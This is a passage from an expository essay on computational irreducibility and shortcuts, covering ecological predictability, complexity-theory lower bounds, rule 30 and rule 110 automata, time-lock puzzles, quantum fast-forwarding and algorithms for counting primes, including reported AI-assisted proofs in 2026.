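Philosophers have written little in direct reply to this argument, and Zwirn does not discuss it. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He considers Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which people of two types move if too many of their neighbours are of the other type. The town ends up segregated even when nobody minds a fairly mixed neighbourhood. Simulation may be the only way to find the final pattern, but a computer can finish the simulation before the real town changes. Lohse sees no reason to deny that this is a prediction. Unlike Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument, Lohse's does not depend on lowering the standard, but it requires a correct model and a computer that runs faster than the process.

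*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and attributes irreducibility to "our failure to identify the relevant variables and control parameters". This fits gases, but not a universal automaton whose average colour depends on whether some computation halts. The automaton also illustrates the distinction between two sources of surprise in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), which calls emergence "direct" if the map from small-scale to large-scale states has a short description, and "incompressible" if it does not. Averaging has a short description, even when the average itself is hard to predict.

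### Ecosystems

Ecologists have a practical interest in the question, because it affects whether better data would improve their forecasts. Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011), in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, distinguish realized predictability, which existing models achieve, from intrinsic predictability, which the best possible model would achieve. They argue that many ecosystems are computationally irreducible and that their intrinsic predictability is therefore low. They give three reasons:

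- Nobody can say in advance which features of a new environment will matter to a species.
- Species interact in networks, so a change in one spreads to others, and a warming climate brings together species that have never met.
- Living things create new opportunities for other living things, as trees did for climbing animals, so the set of possible states keeps growing.

The first reason is missing knowledge, which lowers realized predictability by Beckage and colleagues' own distinction. The second is partly the same, since nobody has data on species that have never met. Having many interactions does not rule out a shortcut either, as the gas laws show. The third reason may be a deep obstacle, but it differs from irreducibility. An irreducible process has a definite rule that one could run, whereas Beckage and colleagues suggest that nobody could write down the possible states beforehand.

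They carefully distinguish irreducibility from chaos, in which small errors in the starting state grow. But one of their main illustrations shows three runs of an automaton whose starting rows differ in a single cell and whose later patterns differ greatly. This shows sensitivity to the starting state, which rule 90 also has even though it has a shortcut.

Beckage and colleagues also claim that people can learn the future of an irreducible system only by letting it evolve in real time. But irreducibility only prevents skipping steps, and a computer may be able to run each step faster than the system does. With correct rules for individual trees, an exact starting state and a fast computer, someone could simulate a century of forest growth in much less than a century. This would count as a prediction under their own definition, so even an irreducible forest could have high intrinsic predictability.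 The simulation would be too slow only if the outcome depended on such fine detail that no computer could calculate it as fast as the forest grows.

Their evidence from invasive species is no stronger. Ecologists have struggled to predict which introduced species will spread, but poor data or chaos would also make this difficult. Elliott-Graves (2023), in *Ecological Complexity*, offers another explanation, that the causes in ecosystems vary from place to place and over time, and thinks ecologists have the tools to deal with this. Beckage and colleagues themselves accept that the overall mix of species in a forest can be roughly predictable even if nobody can tell which tree will fill a particular gap.

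### Exact, approximate or probable

Much of the dispute disappears once each side says what it means by "predictable":

| Meaning | What someone must show to call a system unpredictable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Finding the exact state takes about as much work as running the process | Rule 30, probably |
| Approximate | No quick method comes within a stated error | Not the pressure of a gas at rest |
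| Probable | No quick method does noticeably better than quoting the usual frequencies | Rule 30's centre cell, perhaps |

Bedau needs only the exact meaning, for which there is not yet a proof. Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that such a proof would not establish the other two meanings. Beckage and colleagues need one of those two, because ecologists do not forecast the exact state of a forest.

Ecologists could test whether irreducibility makes a forest hard to predict by simulating one, so that they know every rule and the exact starting state. If quick methods fail to predict the simulated mix of species, missing data and measurement errors cannot be the reason, and irreducibility becomes a plausible explanation. If quick methods work in the simulation but fail in the real forest, the likelier causes are poor data, chaos or the wrong rules.

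## Systems proved or believed to have no shortcut

The evidence that a process has no shortcut varies widely in strength. For rule 30, it consists mainly of failed attempts to find one. For universal machines, there is a proof that no shortcut works for every starting state. Other results, such as the one for rule 110, fall between these because they depend on unproved but widely held assumptions.

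### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye cite, two-tape Turing machines can solve more yes-or-no problems if they have slightly more than log n times as many steps, where n is the length of the input. For example, some problem can be solved in about n² (log n)^1.1 steps but not in n² steps.

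The proof adds a time limit to the argument Turing used for the halting problem. Let D be a program whose input is the text of another program M, followed by any number of filler symbols. D runs M on this same input, but stops after n² (log n)^1.1 steps if M has not finished. D answers "no" if M answers "yes", and answers "yes" in every other case.

Suppose some M always gives the same answers as D and takes only about n² steps. D takes about log n times as long to simulate M, because it has to keep looking up M's instructions. The clock may stop M too early on a short input, but with enough filler, (log n)^1.1 exceeds log n by as large a factor as necessary, so M finishes in time. D then gives the opposite of M's answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree.

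Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that no machine can give a universal machine's answers more than about log² n times faster on all inputs. The problem above needs more than n² steps, and a universal machine running the program for it takes about n² (log n)^2.1 steps. If another machine always gave the same answers (log n)^2.1 times faster, it would solve the problem in n² steps, which is impossible. The exponent 2.1 could be any number above 2, so the limit on the speedup is just above log² n. For n = 1,000,000 this is a factor of about 400, which would matter to a programmer but is tiny compared with the speedup for rule 90.

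This limit applies only to methods that work for every starting state, but one can also build a single run that has almost no shortcut. A machine can work through the numbers n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, solving for each n a problem that takes about n⁹ steps and, by the theorem, cannot be solved in n^8.9. It shows the nth answer in a fixed cell after about n¹⁰ steps. If a predictor could compute that cell's colour at step t in only t^0.89 steps, it would solve the nth problem in about n^8.9 steps, which is impossible.

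This works only because we can choose a starting state that makes the machine run a program designed to be hard. The theorem does not cover starting states that nobody designed this way, such as the single black cell of rule 30.

### Two results about less artificial problems

Until recently, complexity theorists had very few strong lower bounds for problems that people had other reasons to study. One such problem is the permanent of an n × n table of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant uses the same products but gives half of them a minus sign, so here it is ad − bc.

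The determinant and the permanent of a 20 × 20 table are both sums of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Those minus signs allow one row to be subtracted from another without changing the result, so a few thousand operations are enough to find the determinant. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that, for an n × n table, any method built only from additions and multiplications needs a number of operations that eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ operations. Arithmetic modulo 2 is an exception, because plus and minus are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant.

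Both proofs end with a diagonal argument, like the one in the hierarchy theorem. The proofs do not apply to programs that can do more than add and multiply, such as inspect digits. For programs in general, the corresponding conjecture is that P differs from NP, and Aaronson was 96% confident in it.

A month earlier, an equally well-established belief had turned out to be false. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables, such as "a is true or b is false or c is true". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods were known, but they still took 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that c cannot be made as small as one likes. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*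 (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows.

OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at about the same time. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the best version of that algorithm still tries every choice unless the formula has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such a formula. A shortcut can therefore exist mathematically without helping with any case that anyone could write down.

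The refutation matters for irreducibility because researchers had believed the hypothesis after many people looked for a shortcut and failed, and they believe rule 30 has no shortcut for the same reason. In another example, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that the fastest possible method for multiplying two n-digit whole numbers takes n log n steps. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of AI proofs on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, includes a method that takes fewer.

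### Rule 110 and parallel computers

Cook's construction was too slow to show that rule 110 is hard to predict. It used an intermediate system that encoded the contents of a Turing machine's tape as a number and represented that number by repeating a symbol that many times, so each extra cell of tape at least doubled the length of the encoding.

Neary and Woods avoided this in 2006 by using a Turing machine with a circular tape whose head moves in only one direction. A cyclic tag system is well suited to imitating such a machine because it deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds them at the back. The string then stays about as long as the tape. The circular machine can simulate one step of an ordinary Turing machine in at most about one trip round the tape, so rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown.

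Predicting rule 110 is therefore P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by a program that uses very little memory. For rule 110, the input is a starting row, a cell and a number of steps t, and the running time may be polynomial in t.

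Adding a million numbers one after another takes 999,999 additions, but half a million processors can finish in 20 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of rounds that grows like a power of log n, where n is the size of the input. If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be.

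Most complexity theorists think that some problems in P are not in NC, although this is unproved. If they are right, no parallel computer of reasonable size can predict rule 110 for every starting row in anything like log t rounds. A computer with one processor per cell can do it in t rounds. Under rule 90, by contrast, each later cell is a sum of starting cells modulo 2, so a parallel computer can find it by adding those cells in pairs. For t = 1,000,000 this takes about 20 rounds, whatever the starting row.

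But P-completeness does not rule out smaller savings, such as a method that takes √t rounds. It also sets no direct limit on the total work, since some P-complete problems take only about as many steps as their input has symbols. One example is working out the output of a given logic circuit, which a program can do one gate at a time. The hierarchy theorem does set a weak limit. Because rule 110 simulates Turing machines with a polynomial slowdown, the number of steps taken by any predictor that works for all starting rows must sometimes be at least some fixed power of t. That power may be well below 2, so the known results still permit a large shortcut.

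### Moore's predictable automata

In the late 1990s the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that some automata have shortcuts even though, unlike rule 90, they are not additive. In one family, the colours form a group, which is a set with an associative multiplication that can be undone, and a cell's new colour is the product of two old colours.

The symmetries of a triangle give a small example with six colours. Each symmetry has two parts: s, which is 1 if it turns the triangle over and 0 if not, and r, which is 0, 1 or 2 and gives the amount of rotation. If the left cell has parts s₁ and r₁ and the right cell s₂ and r₂, the new cell has

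s = s₁ + s₂ modulo 2,

r = r₁ + r₂ modulo 3 if s₁ = 0, and r = r₁ − r₂ modulo 3 if s₁ = 1.

The rule is not additive, because the sign in front of r₂ depends on s, another part of the colour. But the s values never depend on the r values and follow a simple additive rule of their own, so we can find any s value at any step directly. Once we know the s values, we know all the signs, and each step is just a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions of r values.

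Two such steps combine into one pattern of additions and subtractions, two of these combine into a pattern for four steps, and so on. For a million steps, 20 rounds of combining are enough. Each round takes a parallel computer about log t operations, where t is the number of steps. That is about 20 operations per round here, so the total is around 400 rather than a million.

Moore proved that this method works for any solvable group, meaning one that splits into layers like these, each additive once the layers beneath it are known. The method doesn't always reduce the total work, because combining the patterns uses many processors and can take more operations than running the rule. For some related automata, though, he found methods that take an ordinary computer about t steps, t log² t steps, or t to some power below 2, compared with t² for running the rule.

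Moore also applied his method to the elementary rule 18, under which a cell becomes black if it was white and exactly one of its neighbours was black. From a random start, the row breaks up into regions that behave like rule 90. The boundaries between these regions appear to move at random and cancel in pairs when they meet, but Moore's method predicts their positions after t steps in about log² t parallel time.

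Many groups cannot be split in this way. The smallest is the group of 60 rotations of an icosahedron. Moore and colleagues showed that circuits whose gates multiply in such a group can compute any logical function, and that evaluating these circuits is P-complete. Rule 30 is not a group multiplication, but nobody has found a way to split it into layers either. In the triangle rule, the part that sets the signs evolves independently of the rest, whereas in rule 30 the cells whose values are multiplied also receive the results of earlier multiplications.

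### The three questions about rule 30

Wolfram set three problems in 2019, with a prize of $10,000 for each. They all concern the centre column of rule 30 started from one black cell:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic?
2. Does each colour occur equally often on average?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps?

The prizes seem to be unclaimed as of December 2026. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler listed all three problems as open in October, and none of the results by OpenAI's model in Fortnow's selection is about rule 30.

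Problem 1 has seen the most progress. Jen's proof that no two columns can both become periodic uses the fact that two neighbouring columns determine the column to their left. Suppose two neighbouring columns repeat with period p from step T onwards. Then the column to their left does too, and so does every column further left. A column far enough to the left is white until well after step T + p, because the growing triangle has not yet reached it. Since it is white for a whole period, it would have to stay white forever. But the left edge of the triangle is always black and eventually reaches that column, so the two neighbouring columns cannot both become periodic.

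The argument cannot rule out a single periodic column, because it also applies to rule 90, which has one when it starts from black cells at −1 and 1. The pattern is then symmetrical, so the centre cell always has two neighbours of the same colour and stays white. Condrey points out that a proof for rule 30 must therefore use more than the fact that the rule can be run sideways. Condrey's proof that no column settles on one colour does use more, but the question remains open for every longer period.

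The centre column could also become periodic if the regular stripes on the left of the pattern spread across it, but the boundary of the stripes is moving left, away from the centre. Wolfram measured its average speed over about 100,000 steps as 0.252 cells per step. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, using an exact definition of the boundary, found 0.244 over 524,288 rows, by which point the boundary was about 128,000 cells from the centre. The boundary fluctuates around its average path like a random walk, so its typical deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Returning to the centre would take an extremely large fluctuation, though no proof rules one out.

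For problem 2, the counts up to a billion cells are as even as expected from coin tosses. An even split is proved for a random starting row, but this gives no information about a start from one black cell, according to *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026). Rule 90, for example, has the same even split from a random row, but from one black cell, every later cell of its centre column is white.

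Problem 3 is the one about shortcuts. The best known general methods take about n²/log n steps. Nearly all the lower bounds anyone can prove for problems like this come from the time needed to read the input, which here is the number n, with only about log n digits. For n = 1,000,000, the proven minimum is therefore about twenty steps, while the best known methods take tens of billions.

Wolfram acknowledges that the threshold of n steps is somewhat arbitrary. A method that took n^1.2 steps would be a very large shortcut compared with running the rule, but the answer to problem 3 could still be "yes". A proof of "yes" would therefore not establish that the column is irreducible in the usual sense. Wolfram suggests asking instead about n to any power below 2.

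Computing a result without the earlier ones does not necessarily save work, as the digits of π show. Until the 1990s people assumed that finding the nth digit required all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to compute the nth binary digit of π on its own, but the method still takes at least on the order of n steps.

A proof by Nersissian rules out one limited class of shortcuts for rule 30, small finite automata. These machines have a fixed number of internal states, read the binary digits of n one at a time, and then give the nth cell of a column. Any such machine for rule 30's centre column, reading the last digit first, needs at least 8,191 states. A small one is enough for the column next to the centre in rule 150, because it needs to remember only whether the number of zeros at the end of n is even or odd.

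The last a digits of n pick out every 2ᵃ-th cell of the column. After reading them, a machine must be in a state that, together with the remaining digits, determines the value of each of these cells. For a from 0 to 12 there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 4,096 = 8,191 possible endings. Nersissian checked the first 131,072 cells and found that all 8,191 endings give different sequences of cell values, so each ending needs its own state. A larger machine is still possible, and so are shortcuts that need more memory for larger n, like the method for powers of 3.

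### Repeated squaring

Cryptographers have a practical use for processes without shortcuts. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed locking a message so that it can't be read until a certain amount of computing time has passed. Their lock uses repeated squaring, which means squaring a number x, keeping only the remainder after division by N, and doing this t times. N is the product of two large primes, p and q. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using many computers at once does not obviously help.

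Anyone who knows p and q has a shortcut. After t squarings the result is x to the power 2ᵗ, and if x and N have no common factor, Euler's theorem allows the exponent to be reduced modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

Take N = 33, x = 2 and ten squarings. Done step by step, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. With the factors 3 and 11, (p − 1)(q − 1) = 2 × 10 = 20. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves 4 modulo 20, the answer is 2⁴ = 16. For a million squarings, the step-by-step method takes a million steps, while someone who knows the factors can find 2 to the power 1,000,000 modulo 20 in about twenty squarings. (With such a small N, one could also notice that the results repeat every four steps. For an N of several hundred digits the cycle is normally far too long to find.)

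So the person who sets the puzzle can compute the answer almost at once and use it to hide a key. It is conjectured, but not proved, that everyone else has to do the squarings. Lior Rotem and Gil Segev proved in 2020 that any method for speeding up the squarings that uses only arithmetic modulo N, without looking at the digits of the numbers, could be turned into a method for factoring N. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

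Rivest set a public puzzle of this kind, LCS35, in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It had a 2,048-bit N and required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. He expected it to take about 35 years, even for someone who kept buying faster computers. Bernard Fabrot solved it in April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. A second team was then within weeks of solving it on specially designed hardware, which needed only about two months for the calculation.

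Fabrot carried out all the squarings, at an average of roughly 700,000 per second, without finding a shortcut. The assumption that nobody can skip a step still stands. Rivest's estimate of how long each step would take was wrong by a factor of ten because software and processors for multiplying large numbers improved faster than he had expected.

Another supposedly sequential function turned out to have a partial shortcut. In 2022 researchers proposed MinRoot for the Ethereum blockchain. Each step takes a fifth root modulo a large prime, which was thought to need a couple of hundred multiplications one after another. In 2024 Alex Biryukov and colleagues showed how a large parallel computer could do it with fewer successive multiplications. The fifth root of a product is the product of the fifth roots, so an attacker can store the roots of many small primes in advance. Many processors then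 search at once for a number that is related to the input in a known way and splits into those primes. Multiplying the stored roots gives the answer, and the processors can multiply many pairs at the same time. MinRoot's steps must still run in order, but a powerful attacker can finish each one sooner than its designers assumed.

### Quantum systems

The same question arises for quantum systems, which evolve according to the Hamiltonian, an operator that represents the system's energy. A quantum computer can simulate another quantum system, and physicists say it fast-forwards that system if it finds the state after time t with much less than t units of work.

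Dominic Berry, Graeme Ahokas, Richard Cleve and Barry Sanders proved in 2007 that no general method can do this. Their proof starts from an earlier result that even a quantum computer must look up at least N/2 of N hidden bits to find their parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

A particle can move along two parallel tracks with N + 1 places each. Between one place and the next, it stays on its track if the corresponding bit is 0 and switches to the other if the bit is 1. With a suitable Hamiltonian, it reaches the far end after a time proportional to N, and its track then gives the parity. A simulator that found the particle's final state with far fewer than N look-ups would also find the parity with fewer look-ups than parity requires. So the number of look-ups must grow at least in proportion to the simulated time t.

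This is a proof without unproved assumptions, but like the result for universal machines it applies to methods that must work for every case. Some particular quantum systems can be fast-forwarded:

- A single spin in a constant magnetic field rotates at a steady rate, so its state depends only on what is left of the angle after removing whole turns.
- If the Hamiltonian is a sum of terms that each involve a few particles and do not interfere with one another, each term can be treated separately in the same way.
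- For electrons that hop between n places without affecting each other, an n × n table describes the motion, and repeated squaring gives its powers.

Measuring the energy of an unknown system to a precision of 1/t takes a time of about t. Yosi Atia and Dorit Aharonov proved in 2017 that the systems that can be fast-forwarded, like these exceptions, are exactly those whose energy can be measured much more precisely than the computing effort would normally allow.

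A state of definite energy E changes over time only by a phase, a rotation through an angle Et. If a quantum computer can measure E precisely in few steps and write it into a separate register, it can apply the whole rotation at once, even for a huge t, and then erase the register by running the measurement backwards. Conversely, the standard way to measure the energy precisely is to let the system evolve for a long time and see how far the phase has turned. If a quantum computer can simulate that long evolution in few steps, it can also measure the energy in few steps.

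Atia and Aharonov also gave a reason to think such systems are special. If all Hamiltonians of a certain simple type could be fast-forwarded by an exponential factor, quantum computers could solve in polynomial time every problem that an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory, which hardly anyone expects.

The system inside Peter Shor's quantum factoring algorithm is an exception, because it has a shortcut. Each step multiplies a number by a fixed number *a*, modulo *N*. A million steps multiply it by *a* to the power 1,000,000, which repeated squaring finds in about twenty squarings. This lets a quantum computer very precisely measure the phase that one step adds to certain quantum states, and use that phase to find the factors of *N*. A large enough quantum computer could therefore factor the modulus of a time-lock puzzle like LCS35 and open it without doing the trillions of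 squarings.

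## Prime numbers as a test case

A very simple procedure, the sieve of Eratosthenes, generates the primes. It starts with the whole numbers from 2 upwards, keeps 2 and crosses out its other multiples, then does the same with the next surviving number, 3, and so on. The survivors, which begin 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, are irregularly spaced. Wolfram mentions in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* that people had noticed the apparent randomness of the primes thousands of years before rule 30. Mathematicians know far more about the primes than about rule 30, so the primes are a good example of the hidden structure a random-looking sequence can have.

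Whether the primes have a shortcut depends on what one wants to know about them. For numbers up to 10²⁴, the rough amounts of work are as follows, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors in the largest figures:

| Question | Direct method | Best known method |
|---|---|---|
| Which numbers up to 10²⁴ are prime? | 10²⁴ steps | 10²⁴ steps |
| Is this 24-digit number prime? | 10¹² divisions | 1,000 multiplications |
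| Roughly how many primes are there up to 10²⁴? | 10²⁴ steps | 150 terms of a sum |
| Exactly how many are there? | 10²⁴ steps | 10¹² steps |
| Which prime is number 10²² in the list? | 10²⁴ steps | 10¹² steps |
| Which prime comes next after this 24-digit one? | Testing about 30 numbers | The same |

So reducibility depends on both the system and the question asked about it, as the difference between predicting one cell and a whole row of rule 90 suggested.

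### Listing the primes and testing one number

To list the primes up to a million, one needs to cross out only the multiples of the 168 primes below 1,000, because every composite number up to a million is divisible by one of them. This takes about 2.1 million crossings-out. Writing out the 78,498 primes takes about 460,000 digits, so no method can be much faster. Wolfram notes in *Finding primes* that this sieve suits someone who wants every prime, but that testing a single number takes much less computation.

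The obvious way to test whether a number N is prime is to divide it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root, which for a 100-digit number means about 10⁵⁰ divisions. A faster test uses Fermat's little theorem. If N is prime and a is not a multiple of N, then a to the power N − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For N = 91 and a = 2, we can use the fact that 2¹² = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, which leaves remainder 1. Since 2⁹⁰ = (2¹²)⁷ × 2⁶, it leaves the same remainder as 2⁶, which is 64. The remainder isn't 1, so 91 is not prime. The calculation doesn't give the factors, 7 and 13, and nobody knows a comparably fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of a large number.

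Repeated squaring makes the test fast even for very large N, but some composite numbers pass it. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with a = 2, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1. In 1976 Gary Miller introduced a stronger version that also checks the remainders from the intermediate squarings. If N is prime, only remainders of 1 and −1 have squares that leave remainder 1. For N = 341, 2⁸⁵ leaves remainder 32, and the square of 32 leaves remainder 1, so 341 is composite. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that any odd composite number fails this test for at least three-quarters of the possible values of a, so a few dozen random choices make an error extremely unlikely. Jonathan Sorenson and Jonathan Webster showed in 2015 that, for numbers up to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, using the first thirteen primes as values of a is enough to identify every composite. Testing all thirteen takes the thousand or so multiplications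 given in the table.

In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test, now called AKS, that is always right and takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of digits. It uses the fact that a number N greater than 1 is prime exactly when N divides every entry of row N of Pascal's triangle except the 1s at the ends. In row 5 these entries are 5, 10, 10 and 5, while in row 4 they are 4, 6 and 4, and 4 does not divide 6. When N is large, the row has too many entries to check one by one. But the entries are the coefficients of (z + 1)ᴺ, and AKS treats zʳ as 1 for a fairly small r, which combines them into only r sums. Repeated squaring gives these sums without writing out the row. A composite number could pass this check, so the test repeats it with z + 2, z + 3 and so on. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved that a number that passes a limited set of these checks must be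 a prime or a power of a prime, and powers are easy to recognise.

The first version of the AKS primality test took up to about d¹² steps for a number with d digits, and later versions take about d⁶. Programs still use Miller's test because it is much faster.

### Estimating how many primes there are

Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 13.8. A crude estimate of the number of primes up to x is therefore x/ln x, which gives 72,382 for a million, nearly 8% below the true count of 78,498. The logarithmic integral, li(x), is more accurate because it adds up the changing density 1/ln t from 0 to x instead of using the density at x throughout. It gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many, an error of less than 0.2%.

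A short sum also gives li(x) for very large x. For x = 10²⁴ it gives 18,435,599,767,366,347,775,144, which matches the true count of primes, 18,435,599,767,349,200,867,866, in the first 12 of 23 digits.

The error depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. This function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on, extended to complex numbers s for which the sum does not converge. Bernhard Riemann showed in 1859 that the difference between the true count and its smooth estimate is a sum of waves, one for each zero with a real part between 0 and 1. A zero with real part b gives a wave whose height grows roughly like x to the power b. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all these zeros have real part ½. Because the zeros lie symmetrically about the line where the real part is ½, this would make the waves as small as possible.

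Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, li(x) differs from the number of primes up to x by less than (√x × ln x) / (8π) for every x of at least 2,657. For x = 1,000,000 this limit is 1,000 × 13.8 / 25.1, or about 550, and the actual error is 130.

A pattern in these errors can hold for many cases and then fail. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, li(x) is above the true count for every x up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it falls below the count near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Similarly, the even split of black and white in the first billion cells of rule 30's centre column does not guarantee that the split stays even.

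### Counting them exactly

Finding the other 11 digits of the number of primes up to 10²⁴ is much harder, but it doesn't require listing them all. Ernst Meissel developed a method for counting primes without a full list in the 1870s, and Derrick Henry Lehmer improved it in 1959. It can be done by hand for the primes up to 100. The cube root of 100 is about 4.6, and the primes below it are 2 and 3.

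1. Count the numbers up to 100 that neither 2 nor 3 divides. Subtract the 50 multiples of 2 and the 33 multiples of 3, then add back the 16 multiples of 6 that this removed twice. The result is 33.
2. These 33 numbers are 1, the primes above 3, and products of exactly two primes above 3. A product of three such primes would be larger than 100. The products are 25, 35, 49, 55, 65, 77, 85, 91 and 95, so there are nine.
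3. Take away the nine products and the number 1, which leaves 23 primes above 3. Adding 2 and 3 themselves gives 25.

In the second step, the smaller factor of each product is above the cube root of x, so the larger is less than x^(2/3). The method therefore needs the primes only up to that point, which is 10¹⁶ for x = 10²⁴. The first step has a great many terms when x is large, but in 1985 Jeffrey Lagarias, Victor Miller and Andrew Odlyzko organised them so that the whole calculation takes about x^(2/3) operations.

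In 1987, Lagarias and Odlyzko published a different method that uses Riemann's waves and takes about √x steps. The sum of the waves approaches the exact count very slowly, because the count jumps at every prime and it takes many smooth waves to approximate a jump. They therefore replaced the sharp cut-off at x with a gradual one, spread over a short stretch of numbers. The calculation then needs only a limited number of zeros, and sieving the short stretch corrects the error from the gradual cut-off. A longer stretch needs fewer zeros but more sieving, and the total work is smallest when each part takes about √x steps.

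Jan Büthe, Jens Franke, Alexander Jost and Thorsten Kleinjung used a method of this kind in 2010 to compute the count for 10²⁴, but their calculation assumed the Riemann hypothesis. David Platt obtained the same number in 2012 without that assumption. He used tens of billions of zeros, computed with guaranteed error bounds, and proved a limit on the effect of the rest.

The x^(2/3) method has since counted primes up to larger numbers, although it is slower in theory. David Baugh and Kim Walisch used a refined version in 2022 to count the primes up to 10²⁹. Its steps are simple operations on whole numbers, while the other method needs high-precision arithmetic for every zero, and at these sizes the difference in constant factors determines which is faster.

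### Finding the nth prime

A fast method for counting primes also gives a fast way to find the nth prime. The nth prime is roughly n ln n, and Booker and Carr, in *The Nth Prime Algorithm*, start from a more exact formula. For n = 1,000,000, it gives 15,480,992, which is 4,871 below the millionth prime, 15,485,863. Counting the primes up to the estimate shows how many primes lie between it and the target, and sieving that short stretch finds the prime itself.

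Their website does this with stored counts. For primes below 30 trillion, it divides the number line into bins of 19,219,200 numbers and stores the number of primes in each. The program adds up these counts until the total reaches n, then sieves that bin. A room full of workstations took nine hours to compute the table. For larger primes, the site stores the difference between li(x) and the true count at every billionth number up to 10¹⁷. Booker and Carr improve the first estimate with a more accurate formula of Riemann's, which brings it within a billion of the answer in this range. These tables cover only a finite range, so the general method has to compute the count afresh for each n.

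Zwirn and Delahaye suggested that the nth prime might be an irreducible function, but it is not. By their theorem, no method can compute an irreducible function more than a constant factor faster than listing all its earlier values. Each prime differs from the one before in at least one digit, so a machine that lists the first n primes takes at least n steps, even if it writes each one over the last. Let x be an estimate of the nth prime, about n ln n. The method of Lagarias and Odlyzko counts the primes up to x in about √x steps on an ordinary computer.

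The definition is about Turing machines, whose heads must travel to each stored number. But the method stores only about x^(1/4) numbers, so travel multiplies the time by at most about that much. The total time is then at most about x^(3/4), apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of x. Even if the program has to repeat the count dozens of times to find the right place, it takes far fewer than n steps when n is large. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below x = 10²⁴, while x^(3/4) is 10¹⁸.

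Wolfram had already noted in 2002 that the nth prime "can also be computed fairly efficiently". He did not suggest a shortcut as large as the one for rule 90, and none is known. The work required by known methods still grows like a power of n, not like a power of the number of digits in n. As with rule 30, nobody has proved that it must. Some questions about the count take less work than the count itself. In 2012, Terence Tao, Ernest Croot and Harald Helfgott showed how to find whether the number of primes in an interval near x is odd or even in about x^(1/2 − c) steps, where c is a small positive constant.

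### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis remained unproved for 167 years, and several partial results came in the months before its proof. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of its model Claude had raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. This did not improve the bound on the error of li(x), because a single zero off the line would break it. *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) discusses an announced proof of a weaker statement, that all the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. That is enough to bound the error by a fixed power of x with an exponent less than 1.

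On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that it proves the same statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

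According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the release contains five theorems. One is the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function whose terms have weights that depend on remainders. In an example from Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 get weight +1, those that leave 3 get −1, and even numbers get 0. Such functions describe how the primes are distributed among the possible remainders. Of the primes up to a million, 39,175 leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and 39,322 leave remainder 3.

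Mathematicians had already derived many results from these hypotheses, and these are now theorems:

- Schoenfeld's bound on the error of li(x) holds for every x from 2,657 onwards.
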